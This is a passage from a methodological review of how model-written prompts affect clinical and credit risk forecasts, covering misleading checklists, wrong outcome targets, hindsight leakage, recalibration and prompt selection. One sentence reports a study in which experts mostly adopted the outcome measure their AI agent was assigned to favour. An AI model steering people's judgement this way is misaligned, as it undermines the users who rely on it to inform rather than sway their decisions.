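Data from Pawelek's lender show that a sensible list of warning signs can mislead. For a short-term loan, such a list would probably include bounced payments and existing payday loans. Among 45,983 past loans, bounced payments had almost no correlation with a loan losing money (−0.016), and borrowers with more payday loans were slightly less likely to cause a loss (a correlation of −0.148). Underwriters had already approved all these borrowers, so the same signs may predict losses better among applicants in general. A model would need the lender's records to find either correlation.

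In *When Does a Classifier Help an LLM?*, Datta and Prahallad (2026) tested what happens when a prompt contains fewer weak features. They gave Claude Sonnet 5 the records of 2,000 credit-card clients, 22.1% of whom defaulted, along with 12 examples of other clients. To choose which features and examples to show the model, they used a random forest, which averages many decision trees, trained on 24,000 clients. The table gives the main results. Sensitivity is the share of defaulters that each method flagged.

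| Prompt or model | AUROC | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|
| All 23 features, random examples | 0.719 | 0.473 |
| The same, with a list of the most important features | 0.728 | 0.489 |
| Only the eight most important features | 0.723 | 0.543 |
| All features, hardest cases as examples | 0.713 | 0.348 |
| All features, clearest cases as examples | 0.720 | 0.403 |
| Eight features plus the random forest's forecast | 0.782 | 0.491 |
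| Random forest alone | 0.790 | 0.373 |

Dropping the 15 weaker features helped the model catch more defaulters. It flagged about 23% of clients instead of 20%, and the share of flagged clients who defaulted barely changed. Both sets of carefully chosen examples made the model miss defaulters it had caught with random examples. A prompt optimizer that picks instructive cases could cause the same problem.

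None of these changes had a significant effect on the AUROC. Dropping the weak features changed it by 0.005, with an interval from −0.013 to 0.022. The study is therefore evidence that irrelevant features and curated examples change who gets flagged, but it does not show that they worsen the ranking. It covers one model and one dataset, and people wrote the prompts.

*Why Large Language Models Fail at Tabular Prediction* (Garnelo and Czarnecki, 2026) gives stronger evidence that extra features can make a model less accurate, though in a less realistic setting. The researchers gave Claude Opus 4.6 tables of numbers with labelled rows and asked it to classify new rows. They varied the width of the tables by using random mixtures of the original columns. The language model was the only one of nine methods whose accuracy fell as the tables got wider. With about 16 or more columns, it did no better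 on most datasets than always guessing the most common class. It could copy the answer from one column among 60 others, so the difficulty was in combining columns rather than finding information. A clinical checklist has named items that the model can interpret with medical knowledge, so the effect at the hospital would probably be milder.

The closest test of a model-derived checklist comes from Pawelek, which compared the scores of a small Gemma model with those of Claude Sonnet 4.6 and turned the differences into five mandatory checks for Gemma. One check capped the score at 3 for anyone with five or more lenders. On 140 applicants, the checklist doubled the share of Gemma's scores that exactly matched Claude's, from 25% to 50%, but Gemma's ranking of applicants showed no sign of improving. Its AUROC went from 0.743 to 0.708, and the interval for the change ran from −0.102 to 0.033. Even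 without the checklist, Gemma had ranked applicants about as well as Claude, whose AUROC was 0.742.

Telling a model to disregard weak facts can also backfire. The lender's original instructions said not to penalize bounced payments and several other factors because each one predicted little alone, but they could still matter in combination. Claude Sonnet 5 and GLM-5.2 followed the rule literally, and only about a quarter of the decisions they reversed were justified, no better than the base rate. After Pawelek narrowed the rule so that it covered each factor only when it appeared on its own, the share rose to 44% and 50%, although these figures come from only nine and four reversals. The older Claude Sonnet 4.6 had never followed the rule, so the correction made no clear difference.

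Using a checklist does not necessarily weaken the ranking of cases. *Automatic Construction of Clinical Scoring Systems with LLM Agents* (2026) used language models to build short clinical checklists in which every item counts equally. Across eight hospital prediction tasks, these checklists had a higher average AUROC than scores from other methods that assign whole-number points. However, they are scored by adding up the items, while the weight of each item in a prompt's checklist depends on the language model that reads it.

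A list that contains only warning signs is a further risk. Jang and colleagues found that their models' explanations usually cited evidence for only one outcome. For one patient, one explanation listed only signs of decline and predicted death, while another listed only signs of recovery and predicted survival. Adding an instruction to weigh the evidence for both outcomes changed the AUROC from 0.760 to 0.755 for one model and from 0.693 to 0.708 for the other. It also slightly improved both models' calibration. The hospital could ask for evidence on both sides, but the ranking probably wouldn't change much.

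The hospital can test whether an item is misleading by removing it from the prompt and running the same labelled cases again. If the AUROC stays the same or rises, the item isn't helping the model rank cases. The hospital can also compare forecasts and death rates for patients with and without the feature the item describes. If forecasts are 0.15 higher for patients with a chronic illness but their death rate is only 0.02 higher, the prompt is causing the model to give chronic illness too much weight.

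### Instructions that define the wrong outcome

A model using a generated prompt may rank patients well for an outcome that the hospital did not ask about. The invented prompt contains a request for the probability of death and a warning about missing "a deteriorating patient". A patient who gets much worse and then recovers fits the warning, so the model may rank that patient above one who shows fewer signs of decline but dies. The words "risk" and "severity" are also vague enough that a model could substitute one outcome for another.

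The problem is harder when past decisions have changed the recorded outcomes. Suppose a child has a 60% risk of harm if the agency does nothing and a 10% risk if it provides services. The agency has provided services to nine in ten such children, so the records show harm in 0.9 × 10% + 0.1 × 60% = 15% of cases. A second child has a 20% risk with or without services. A model that matches the records will rank the second child above the first, although a worker deciding whom to investigate should do the reverse.

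Zhang and Coston found that models often make this mistake when they write code for a predictor. They tested three settings: child welfare, health care and job training. In job training, the right target was a person's expected earnings without the programme. With no guidance, the earlier models chose it in 20% of responses and the newer ones in 78%, far more often than they chose the right target in the other two settings. Zhang and Coston suspect the models had seen the well-known job-training dataset in the research literature on cause and effect. Good results on a well-known dataset may therefore not carry over to a local problem.

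The newer models did much better when the request plainly described how the intervention affects outcomes and when someone will use the predictions, choosing the right target in 448 of 450 responses. The earlier models did so in only 51% to 57%. Some failures were hard to see. One response used training data from both children who received help and children who did not, but presented its forecasts as the risk for a child without help.

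People may not catch such errors. Zhang and Coston cite an Anthropic study in which 92% of expert analysts chose the outcome measure that their AI agent had been randomly assigned to favour. They also describe a widely used healthcare algorithm that predicted spending as a stand-in for medical need. It appeared well calibrated for spending across racial groups, but Black patients were considerably sicker than white patients with the same score.

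AUROC on recorded outcomes cannot reveal a wrong target, because the records contain the same mistake. The hospital or agency has to read how the generated prompt defines the outcome and compare that definition with the decision at hand. In child welfare, low forecasts for the kinds of cases the agency has nearly always investigated are a reason for suspicion. Zhang and Coston tested code and did not measure ranking, so the claim that models make the same error when they write prompts is an inference.

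### Stating what the score is for

People often tell a model why they want a score, and a generated prompt may repeat the explanation. *Seeing the Goal, Missing the Truth* (Cao, Jiang and Xu, 2026) tested the effect of one such explanation. GPT-4o-mini read transcripts of company earnings calls and rated the firm's business sentiment from −1 to 1. It did this with two prompts that were identical except that one added that the score would later help predict the firm's monthly stock return.

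The sample covered S&P 500 firms from 2022 to 2024, and the model's training data ended on October 1, 2023. Each month, the researchers sorted the firms by score and compared the returns of the top and bottom fifths. A wider gap means the score ranked the firms better.

| Period | Gap with the purpose stated | Gap without it |
|---|---|---|
| Before the end of the training data | 1.552% | 1.069% |
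| After the end of the training data | 2.269% | 2.239% |

Stating the purpose seemed to improve the ranking only for months that the training data covered, probably because the model drew on what it had learned about later events. When Cao and colleagues asked the reasoning model GPT-5 to score First Republic Bank for April 2023, it gave 0.3 with the neutral prompt and −0.55 with the prompt that stated the purpose. Its reasoning for the −0.55 score mentioned the bank's failure on May 1.

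For later months, the two rankings were about equally good, and a separate test of forecasting accuracy favoured the neutral prompt. The main danger for ranking is therefore indirect. A hospital that compares prompts on old cases could choose a worse prompt because it appears to do better. Private patient records are unlikely to be in a model's training data, but public medical datasets may be. Garnelo and Czarnecki removed all examples of one class from their prompts, so that no method could learn that class from the remaining examples. Claude Opus 4.6 still recovered the original labels of a breast-cancer dataset almost perfectly.

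Leaving the purpose out of the prompt may not prevent the effect. An earlier exchange in the same conversation, about whether sentiment scores predict stock returns, had nearly the same effect as stating the purpose explicitly. Telling the model to check its reasoning for hindsight reduced the effect by only about 45%. The overall pattern was the same in Gemini 2.5, where the advantage of stating the purpose disappeared after the model's training data ended.

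Zhang and Coston found that an account of the intended use helps a model choose the right target, but the same account can distort scores once the target is final. The hospital could give the full background to the model that writes the prompt, then check that the finished prompt defines the outcome without describing what will follow from the score. It should also run the prompt in a fresh conversation.

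To detect the problem, the hospital can score the same patients with and without the purpose in the prompt and check whether their order changes. If a prompt's advantage disappears on patients treated after the model's training data ended, the prompt probably benefited from the model's memory of that data. Cao and colleagues wrote their own prompts and studied a measure of sentiment, so the effect is unknown when a generated prompt is used to estimate the risk of death directly.

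### What a writer without outcomes can still add

Let x be a patient's record, p a prompt written by a model that has seen no patient outcomes, and f(x, p) the forecast. Since p is the same for everyone, any consistent difference between two patients' forecasts must come from their records. The best possible ranking orders patients by P(Y = 1 | x), the true probability of death on the ward given the record. Rewording the prompt cannot beat that ranking on average, because p contains no information about these patients' outcomes.

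However, the plain prompt may fall well short of that limit, and a better prompt can then help. A forecasting model may have learned from medical texts that a certain drug lowers blood sodium, yet fail to use this when the prescription and the laboratory results are pages apart. An instruction to look at them together can improve the forecast without adding new facts. A stronger model can also write a prompt that includes general knowledge a smaller forecasting model lacks.

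In *LLMs can construct powerful representations and streamline sample-efficient supervised learning*, Demirel, Shi and colleagues (2026) measured this benefit on 15 clinical tasks with records from Stanford Medicine. GPT-5 mini rewrote each patient's record as a summary of risks, protective factors and unknowns for the task, and a conventional classifier learned to predict the outcome from the summaries. Trained on only ten patients who had the outcome and ten who did not, the classifier reached an average AUROC of 0.701 with the summaries, about 0.09 higher than with the original records.

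Much of the advantage with small training sets came from the model's interpretation of the facts. When the researchers removed phrases such as "increases risk", performance fell noticeably with few training patients but hardly at all with the full training set, which had enough outcomes for the classifier to learn what the model had supplied from general knowledge.

Demirel and colleagues also had the model write a fixed template for extracting facts from the records. A template written from the task description alone outperformed the conventional methods, and one written after the model had seen 40 patients with their outcomes did better still. A trained classifier made the predictions from the extracted facts, so the result may not hold for a prompt that asks a language model for a probability directly. It is still good evidence that a model can write useful instructions without seeing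 outcomes, and that outcomes add information the model can't supply itself.

Other high-stakes tests have given similar results. Lee, Nwankwo and Zhou (2026), in *Auditing LLMs for Algorithmic Fairness in Casenote-Augmented Tabular Prediction*, used language models to predict which of four levels of housing 471 homeless clients would reach. An automatic prompt optimizer did not consistently improve accuracy. A random forest trained on past outcomes identified the client's highest earlier placement as the best predictor, and highlighting it in the prompt raised a Llama model's accuracy from 33.1% to 61.5%, almost the same as the random forest's 61.2%. The highlighting also widened the differences in accuracy between groups of clients, which could lead to unfair treatment.

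In the credit study, adding a list of important features to the prompt did not raise the AUROC significantly, although the list also came from past outcomes. The AUROC rose significantly only when Datta and Prahallad added the random forest's forecast for each client. It then reached 0.782, slightly below the 0.790 of the random forest alone. Adding the language model's forecasts to the random forest did not improve the random forest's ranking either. A lender with enough past cases to train a random forest would therefore get no better ranking from the prompt, however well a model wrote it.

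## How generated instructions can distort probabilities, and what recalibration repairs

A generated prompt can make every probability wrong without changing how patients are ranked. Wrong probabilities are easier to fix than a poor ranking, as long as the hospital has enough labelled cases and doesn't change the prompt afterwards.

### A warning that raises every forecast

Suppose a generated prompt includes the sentence "Do not miss a death", and the model responds by raising its forecast for every patient. The simplest way to describe this is as a shift in log-odds. The odds of an event with probability p are p/(1 − p), and the log-odds are the natural logarithm of the odds:

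logit(p) = ln(p / (1 − p)).

Suppose the warning adds 1.5 to the log-odds, which multiplies the odds by about 4.5.

| Forecast without the warning | Log-odds | Log-odds plus 1.5 | Forecast with the warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | −2.94 | −1.44 | 0.19 |
| 0.20 | −1.39 | 0.11 | 0.53 |
| 0.50 | 0.00 | 1.50 | 0.82 |

Suppose a generated instruction raises some patients' forecast risk of death from 0.20 to 0.53 but leaves the order of all the patients the same. The AUROC doesn't change, because it depends only on that order. But if the original forecasts were well calibrated, only 20% of the patients with a forecast of 0.53 will die.

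For the ten patients, the shift raises the average forecast from 0.25 to 0.55, although the death rate is 0.30. The Brier score worsens from 0.165 to 0.224, which is worse than the 0.210 from predicting the death rate for everyone. All ten forecasts now exceed the hospital's threshold of 0.25, so the specialist team visits everyone and the net benefit halves, from 0.133 to 0.067.

The warning also causes the harm of a missed death to be counted twice, because the hospital already took that harm into account when it chose a threshold of 0.25. With the warning in the prompt, the team visits anyone whose forecast would otherwise have been above about 0.07. The hospital would do better to ask the model only for a probability and use the threshold to account for the harm of errors.

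No published experiment appears to have measured how far such a warning moves forecasts, so the 1.5 is only an illustration. For comparison, GPT-4o-mini's rewritten prompts in Kacholia's thesis raised its average forecast from 0.58 to 0.67, a change of about 0.4 in log-odds. A similar upward shift, whatever its cause, would also make the best thresholds high, like those in the brain-haemorrhage study.

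The hospital can check for a shift without knowing any outcomes. It runs the model on the same patients with and without the warning, converts both sets of forecasts to log-odds, and subtracts one from the other. If the difference is about the same for every patient, the warning acts as a uniform shift. If the difference varies widely between patients, and by more than it varies between repeated runs of one prompt, the warning is also changing the ranking.

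### Evidence that wording moves the numbers

Models can respond differently to the same probability when the wording changes. In *Same Probabilities, Different Advice*, Zhang, Cui and colleagues (2026) wrote 240 scenarios about decisions in health care, finance, law, and education and careers. One version of a scenario might give a 60% chance of a good outcome, and another a 40% chance of not getting it. Seven models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, recommended for or against the action, or answered "uncertain", and rated its risk from 1 to 5.

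The recommendation changed between the two versions in 32.4% of comparisons. Nearly all the changes were to or from "uncertain", and only 0.6% of comparisons flipped between yes and no. Describing the chance of a bad outcome raised the risk rating by an average of 0.285 points. The increase was 0.535 when the good outcome had a 20% chance and 0.109 when it had an 80% chance, so subtracting a fixed number would not correct the ratings.

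These ratings are not probabilities, and the wording changed in the case description rather than the instructions. A generated prompt could still have a similar effect if it replaced the chance of death with the chance of survival, or restated figures from the record. When Zhang, Cui and colleagues restated every probability in one standard form, the share of changed recommendations fell from 34.2% to 6.7% in a follow-up test. Similarly, the hospital could easily standardize the wording of the outcome and any figures before a model writes the rest of the prompt.

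Instructions about how to reason can also change risk scores. Panda, Bose and Joshi (2026), in *Reliability Auditing for Downstream LLM tasks in Psychiatry*, asked four models for the risk that each of 50 invented psychiatric patients would need to go to hospital. They started with 15 relevant facts per patient and added up to 50 irrelevant ones, such as eye colour and favourite season. They used four prompts: a neutral one, a logical one that asked for explicit causes, one that stressed the human consequences, and one that gave the model the role of a clinical expert.

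The first five irrelevant facts changed the scores more than any later batch. On average, the scores changed most with the logical prompt and least with the expert role. Panda and colleagues suggest that the logical prompt did worst because it made the model give every fact a numerical weight. For example, one model added 0.5 to a patient's risk because the patient had a driving licence and subtracted 0.5 because the patient was bilingual, giving a clinical-sounding reason for each. A generated checklist that requires a comment on every item could have the same effect.

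The shift grew significantly as facts were added in 10 of the 16 combinations of model and prompt, or in eight after correction for multiple tests, so the effect was less universal than the paper's abstract suggests. The patients were invented and had no outcomes, so the audit cannot show which prompt had the best calibration or ranking. All four prompts also contained an instruction to exclude baseline risk. A forecast can't be expected to match an outcome's frequency if it leaves out how common that outcome is, so the hospital should delete any such instruction from a generated prompt.

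An instruction meant to reduce bias can make a model's predictions less accurate. *Generative Models, Humans, Predictive Models* (Mallari, Adebayo and colleagues, 2024) tested GPT-4o, Llama 3.2 and Mistral NeMo on predicting whether each of 1,000 defendants in Florida would commit another crime within two years. With the basic prompt, all three models answered "yes" too often. The researchers then added an instruction to ignore characteristics such as race and to treat biased decisions as illegal. Llama 3.2 answered "yes" far less often, a drop the researchers call catastrophic, and its accuracy fell for almost every group and version of the prompt. GPT-4o's accuracy mostly stayed the same or improved, and Mistral NeMo's results were mixed.

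A large downward shift in Llama's probabilities would produce this pattern, but yes-or-no answers can't show whether the ranking also changed. The instruction also made the models refuse more often. High refusal rates were more common for Black and Hispanic defendants than for white ones, which could itself lead to unfair treatment.

In the same study, attaching a photo generally made GPT-4o and Llama 3.2 predict fewer new crimes, even when the photo was a blank placeholder. Mallari and colleagues attribute this to the presence of an image. However, only the runs with photos assigned the model the role of a judge, so the role may explain part of the change. Generated prompts often include such roles.

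### Reasoning instructions can help or hurt

Generated prompts usually ask for reasoning before the answer, and the evidence on how this affects calibration is mixed. In *LLM Performance Predictors*, Bachar, Levi and colleagues (2026) studied models that check online content against moderation rules. They found that step-by-step reasoning inflated the models' confidence and harmed calibration, but they give no figures for the effect. Their main results exclude step-by-step reasoning.

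Hassanein, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) found the opposite for mouth lesions. In *Prompt-dependent performance of multimodal AI model in oral diagnosis*, they gave Gemini 2.5 Pro a photo and a short history for each patient and asked for the most likely diagnoses with probabilities. A biopsy provided the correct diagnosis. Calibration was worst with the direct prompt, which was the closest to a plain one.

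| Prompt | Correct first diagnosis | Brier score | Expected calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | 49% | 0.291 | 0.279 |
| Self-reflection | 49% | 0.258 | 0.258 |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 55% | 0.238 | 0.247 |

This is a weak counterexample to the idea that plain prompts are always safer. The researchers did not test whether the differences in calibration could be due to chance. They report 300 cases, yet their comparison of the direct and step-by-step prompts lists only six cases in which one prompt was right and the other wrong, split four to two. A difference of two cases out of 300 is less than one percentage point, not six, which would require a sample of about 33.

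None of the three prompts produced very useful probabilities. A model that is right 49% of the time would get a Brier score of 0.25 by stating a confidence of 0.49 for every case, and the direct and self-reflection prompts both scored worse than that. These probabilities also measure confidence in a diagnosis, while the hospital needs the risk of a future event.

No style of prompt seems to be best everywhere. Xia, Luz de Araujo and colleagues (2025), in *Influences on LLM Calibration*, tested 12 models on factual questions with four styles of prompt, including step-by-step reasoning and worked examples. The best way to estimate a model's confidence varied with the model, the questions and the prompt. The hospital therefore can't predict from a prompt's style whether its forecasts will be too high, too low or too extreme, and has to measure this on its own patients.

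### Three ways to recalibrate

To recalibrate, the hospital runs the finished prompt on past patients whose outcomes it knows, leaving out any patients it used to write or choose the prompt. It then fits a function that corrects the model's forecasts. Finally, it checks the corrected forecasts on a separate group of patients.

An *intercept shift* adds the same number, a, to the log-odds of every forecast. If p is the model's forecast and q is the corrected one,

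logit(q) = logit(p) + a.

The hospital chooses *a* so that the corrected forecasts add up to the number of patients who died. If the warning added 1.5 to the log-odds of otherwise perfect forecasts, *a* should be −1.5. For the ten patients, *a* is −1.21 because three died, while the forecasts without the warning added up to 2.5.

Ten patients are far too few to estimate a reliably. Its standard error is roughly 1/√(Σ q(1 − q)), summed over all patients. Here that is about 0.74, so the 95% interval runs from about −2.7 to 0.2, which includes zero, or no shift. With 200 similar patients, about 60 of whom die, the margin of error falls to about ±0.3.

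An intercept shift has a practical advantage over other methods when a hospital can't link forecasts to individual outcomes. The hospital can estimate the shift, *a*, from the overall death rate among the patients it is forecasting for.

*Platt scaling* adds a slope, b, which changes the spread of the forecasts. *Diagnosis-based mortality prediction for intensive care unit patients via transfer learning* (2025) uses this version:

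logit(q) = a + b × logit(p).

The hospital fits the intercept a and slope b using a logistic regression that predicts the outcome from the log-odds of the forecast alone. A slope below 1 pulls extreme forecasts towards the middle. With a = 0 and b = 0.5, for example, a forecast of 0.95 becomes 0.81, 0.05 becomes 0.19, and 0.5 stays the same. Language models sometimes output a probability of exactly 0 or 1, which has infinite log-odds, so the hospital first has to replace these values with, for example, 0.01 and 0.99.

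Xia and colleagues applied the formula to the probability itself instead of its log-odds. This improved their models' raw probabilities, but no values of a and b in that version leave already correct forecasts unchanged, as a = 0 and b = 1 do in the log-odds version.

In *DIASENTINEL*, Shueh, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained a language model on hospital records to predict who would develop type 2 diabetes within a year. Its average forecast was 21.3%, but only 6.0% of patients developed the disease. Even among patients with a forecast above 50%, only 16% did. Platt scaling gave a slope of 1.005 and an intercept of −1.57, which means the spread of the forecasts was almost exactly right and nearly all the error came from forecasts being too high overall.

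After the correction, the average forecast matched the observed rate, and the forecasts were also close within each risk group.

| Risk group | Average corrected forecast | Observed rate |
|---|---|---|
| High | 0.115 | 0.117 |
| Medium | 0.048 | 0.052 |
| Low | 0.024 | 0.022 |

These figures probably include some of the patients used to fit the correction, although fitting only two numbers to thousands of patients should cause little overfitting. The error came from a trained model, not a prompt, so the case shows that a shift of about 1.5 can occur and that Platt scaling can remove it, but not that a warning would cause one.

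*Isotonic regression* doesn't assume any formula. It sorts patients by forecast, calculates the death rate at each level, and merges neighbouring levels wherever the death rate falls as the forecast rises. The result is a staircase that never goes down. With the plain prompt's forecasts for the ten patients, the steps are:

1. The death rates are 0 at a forecast of 0.1, 1/3 at 0.2, 1/2 at 0.3, 0 at 0.4, and 1 at 0.6.
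2. The rate falls between 0.3 and 0.4, so the method merges those levels. One of the three patients died, for a rate of 1/3.
3. The merged rate equals the rate at 0.2, so all forecasts from 0.2 to 0.4 become 1/3.
4. A forecast of 0.1 becomes 0, and a forecast of 0.6 becomes 1.

Isotonic regression can correct errors that Platt scaling misses, such as forecasts that are accurate at low risk but far too high in the middle. It needs more data because it estimates a separate death rate for each range of forecasts. If the range around 0.6 contained only one earlier patient, and that patient died, the hospital would consider a new patient with a forecast of 0.6 certain to die.

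In *Good Rankings, Wrong Probabilities* (2026), a study of models that predict cancer survival, Platt scaling improved the calibration of all three models it was tested on. Isotonic regression, fitted on about 360 patients, failed in four of five rounds of testing for each model. *Machine Learning Classification of Cryopathy Syndromes* (2026) cites evidence that isotonic regression can do better with more labelled cases. But in *Scaling Recurrence-aware Foundation Models for Clinical Records via Next-Visit Prediction* (2026), isotonic regression created ties between predictions that lowered the AUROC for dementia, while Platt scaling achieved similar calibration without lowering it. A hospital with a few hundred labelled patients should therefore start with Platt scaling, or with an intercept shift if few of them died.

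### Why recalibration cannot restore a lost ranking

An intercept shift and Platt scaling with a positive slope are both strictly increasing functions, so they preserve the order of predicted probabilities, including any ties. The AUROC depends only on this order, so neither method can improve or worsen it.

The appendicitis system in *Language Models as Interfaces, Not Oracles* (2026) ranked children in one German hospital by risk almost perfectly, with an AUROC of 0.982, but its probabilities did not match how often appendicitis occurred. Recalibration brought them closer without changing the ranking.

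The table uses ten patients to compare the two kinds of damage. The warning caused a shift of 1.5, and the risk tiers merged all forecasts into 0.2 or 0.8.

| Forecasts | AUROC | Average forecast | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain prompt | 0.786 | 0.25 | 0.165 |
| Shifted by the warning | 0.786 | 0.55 | 0.224 |
| Shifted, then corrected by −1.5 | 0.786 | 0.25 | 0.165 |
| Merged by risk tiers | 0.690 | 0.44 | 0.220 |
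| Merged, then recalibrated | 0.690 | 0.30 | 0.183 |

Subtracting 1.5 from the log-odds recovers the plain prompt's forecasts exactly. For the merged forecasts, the best possible correction replaces 0.8 with 0.50 and 0.2 with 0.17, the death rates in the two groups. The corrected forecasts are perfectly calibrated on these patients, but their Brier score is still worse than the plain prompt's because patient A, who had the highest original forecast and died, gets the same forecast as patients D and E, who survived.

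Recalibration can improve the overall ranking of patients when different groups get separate corrections. This can help when a checklist makes the model give chronic illness too much weight. A single correction gives all patients with the same forecast the same new forecast, so it can't undo this error. If the hospital fits one correction for patients with a chronic illness and another for everyone else, it can lower the forecasts only where they are too high. *Diagnosis-based mortality prediction for intensive care unit patients via transfer learning* recalibrates separately within each diagnosis group.

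To correct each group separately, the hospital has to know which feature causes the problem and have enough deaths in each group. Deleting the item from the checklist would usually be simpler. Separate corrections also don't change the order of patients within a group, so they can't recover distinctions that the prompt has erased there.

### A correction belongs to one prompt

A recalibration function is valid only for the prompt whose forecasts it was fitted to. Suppose the hospital fits a correction of −1.5 to the prompt with the warning, and someone later deletes the warning. A patient whose forecast should be 0.20 now gets 0.05. The edit may improve the prompt by itself, but combined with the old correction it makes the model miss patients.

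Salem, Pontes and colleagues (2026), in *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models*, measured what happens when a prompt changes but a confidence cut-off fitted to the old prompt stays in place. They gave Qwen3-4B, a small model, multiple-choice questions from school science tests. The system answered a question only if the model's confidence was above the cut-off, which the researchers chose on labelled questions to keep the error rate among answered questions at or below 10%.

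They then tried two other prompts, one in formal academic language and one with instructions to reason step by step. For each, they tested the old cut-off and a new one fitted to that prompt.

| Prompt and cut-off | Error rate among answered questions | Share of questions answered |
|---|---|---|
| Default prompt | 0.073 | 86.9% |
| Formal prompt, old cut-off | 0.078 | 90.0% |
| Formal prompt, new cut-off | 0.078 | 90.0% |
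| Reasoning prompt, old cut-off | 0.203 | 67.4% |
| Reasoning prompt, new cut-off | 0.067 | 36.0% |

The formal wording had little effect. With the reasoning prompt, the old cut-off led to twice the permitted error rate. Refitting the cut-off brought the error rate back within the limit, but the system then declined almost two-thirds of the questions. It correctly answered about 81 of every 100 questions with the default prompt, and about 34 with the reasoning prompt and refitted cut-off.

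The drop in answered questions also shows that the reasoning prompt did more than change the scale of the confidence scores. If the model had given the same answers and ranked them in the same order of confidence, a new cut-off would have selected the same questions, and the system would still have answered about 87%. The reasoning prompt must have made the answers less accurate, or made the model's confidence worse at separating right answers from wrong ones. Refitting the cut-off made the system safe again but couldn't reverse either effect, so going back to the default prompt was the better choice here.

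Salem and colleagues conclude that every change of prompt requires recalibration, and that a few hundred labelled examples are enough. In a related test that moved from one set of questions to another, 25 labelled questions were too few to approve any cut-off, because even if the model answers all 25 correctly, the 95% upper limit on its error rate is 11%, which is higher than the test allowed. With 50 labelled questions, a Llama model could answer 28% of the new set, and with 500 it could answer 70%.

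A hospital could use a similar system to send uncertain cases to a doctor. These experiments used a small model, school questions and prompts written by people, so the size of the effect on mortality forecasts could be quite different. The hospital would still need to refit its cut-off or recalibration function when the prompt changes, because neither contains information about the new prompt.

### Averaging over paraphrases

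If small differences in wording change the forecasts, the hospital can also run several versions of the prompt and average their forecasts. As with repeated runs of one prompt, the Brier score of the average forecast can't be worse than the average Brier score of the individual versions, although the best single version may still score better.

Cox, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Mapping from Meaning*, tested whether paraphrasing a question gives a better measure of uncertainty than repeating it. They collected six answers from GPT-3.5 to each of 1,000 trivia questions and used the variation among the answers to measure uncertainty. When all six answers came from the same wording, this measure separated right answers from wrong ones with an AUROC of 0.790. With six paraphrases, each answered once, the AUROC rose to 0.849 and accuracy did not fall. On a second set of questions, the AUROC rose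 from 0.668 to 0.696.

Spreading 12 answers per trivia question over six paraphrases of the question raised the AUROC from 0.792 to 0.836 for the chat version of Llama 2, but only from 0.875 to 0.881 for the base version. Cox and colleagues take this as a sign that training a model for conversation makes it more sensitive to wording.

The paraphrasing experiment uses AUROC for spotting correct answers as its measure of calibration, but AUROC measures ranking. The results therefore suggest that paraphrasing could help a model tell uncertain cases from clear ones. They don't show that an average predicted risk of 0.3 across paraphrases would match a death rate of 30%. The models tested are also several generations old.

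If every paraphrase keeps the sentence about not missing a death, the average forecast will keep most or all of the shift. The paraphrases must also preserve the outcome exactly, because dropping the words "before leaving hospital" changes the probability being estimated. Averaging pulls forecasts towards the middle, so the average may not be extreme enough even if each version is well calibrated. The hospital should therefore average first and then recalibrate the result, using the same set of paraphrases for every patient.

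## Choosing and testing a prompt before it informs decisions

The hospital now has the doctor's plain prompt, several generated ones and a way to correct their probabilities. It still has to choose a prompt and test how well it works. The order matters because some steps are useful only if the hospital does them before anyone sees the results.

### Fix the outcome and the decision

Before running any candidate prompt, the hospital should write down what the model is forecasting, when it makes the forecast, and what action follows above a given probability. For example, the model could use facts recorded at admission to estimate the probability of death before discharge, and the specialist team could visit any patient above 0.25. Every candidate has to use the same definition and the same patient record. Otherwise a prompt could score better because it predicts something easier.

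Van Calster, Collins and colleagues (2024), in *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions*, argue that medical reasons should determine the threshold. They object to choosing the threshold that maximizes the sum of sensitivity and specificity, because that treats a missed case and a false alarm as equally bad. Their example is ADNEX, a statistical model that estimates the chance that an ovarian tumour is malignant. A threshold of 10% means surgeons accept up to nine needless advanced operations for each needed one. Clinicians from different countries proposed thresholds between 5% and 40%, so the researchers judged the model over that whole range. A hospital whose doctors disagree about a threshold of 0.25 could likewise agree on a range in advance.

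### Divide the past patients

The hospital needs separate groups of patients for writing prompts, choosing between them, fitting the correction and running the final test. *A Methodological Guide on Using Large Language Models for Reproducible Text Annotation* (2026), written for researchers who use models to label texts, recommends 10–20% of the labelled cases for exploring prompts, 40–60% for choosing one and 20–30% for the final evaluation. Researchers may change prompts freely while exploring, but they must stop editing before they start choosing between them.

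For a risk prediction, the number of deaths matters more than these percentages. Van Calster and colleagues cite recommendations of at least 100 to 200 events for a useful evaluation, and comparing the calibration of two models often takes more. If the hospital has 2,000 past patients, of whom 400 died, a final test on a quarter of them would include only 100 deaths. A better division might be:

| Set | Patients | Deaths | Use |
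|---|---|---|---|
| Exploration | 200 | 40 | Finding errors and writing candidates |
| Selection | 500 | 100 | Choosing one candidate |
| Recalibration | 300 | 60 | Fitting the correction |
| Final test | 1,000 | 200 | Comparing the chosen prompt with the plain one |

The final test should use the most recent patients, since they most resemble future ones and the model is least likely to have seen their outcomes in training. All of a person's admissions should go into the same set.

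A hospital with only 100 past patients and 20 deaths can't divide them this way. It would do better to have a model write one prompt without seeing any outcomes, and use all 100 patients to compare that prompt with the plain one. A hospital with a few hundred patients could reuse some of them with SIREN, a method from *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation* (2026). SIREN starts with a fixed list of candidate prompts and a set of cases that weren't used to write them. It repeatedly splits the cases in two, uses one part to weight the candidates and the other to score the result, and combines the scores into an estimate with a confidence interval. The interval describes the whole procedure of choosing a prompt, so the hospital would still need to check the calibration of the prompt it ends up using.

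### Score candidates on their probabilities

A worse set of probabilities can have higher accuracy. At a threshold of 0.25, the plain prompt's forecasts classify seven of the ten example patients correctly. Halving every forecast raises that to eight, because the team no longer visits D and E, who survived, although it also no longer visits B, who died. The halved forecasts have a worse Brier score (0.211 against 0.165) and a lower net benefit (0.100 against 0.133), but a search that selects for accuracy would choose them.

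Van Calster and colleagues found the same problem in real data when they tested ADNEX on 894 women. There were 23% more malignant tumours than the model predicted, so they recalibrated it. This improved the Brier score and the other measures that reward correct probabilities, but markedly worsened accuracy and the F1 score, which combines sensitivity with the share of flagged patients who have the disease. The guide calls a measure *proper* if, on average, no forecast can beat the true probability. The Brier and logarithmic scores are proper, but accuracy is proper only at a threshold of 0.5, and F1 is improper at most thresholds that doctors would use.

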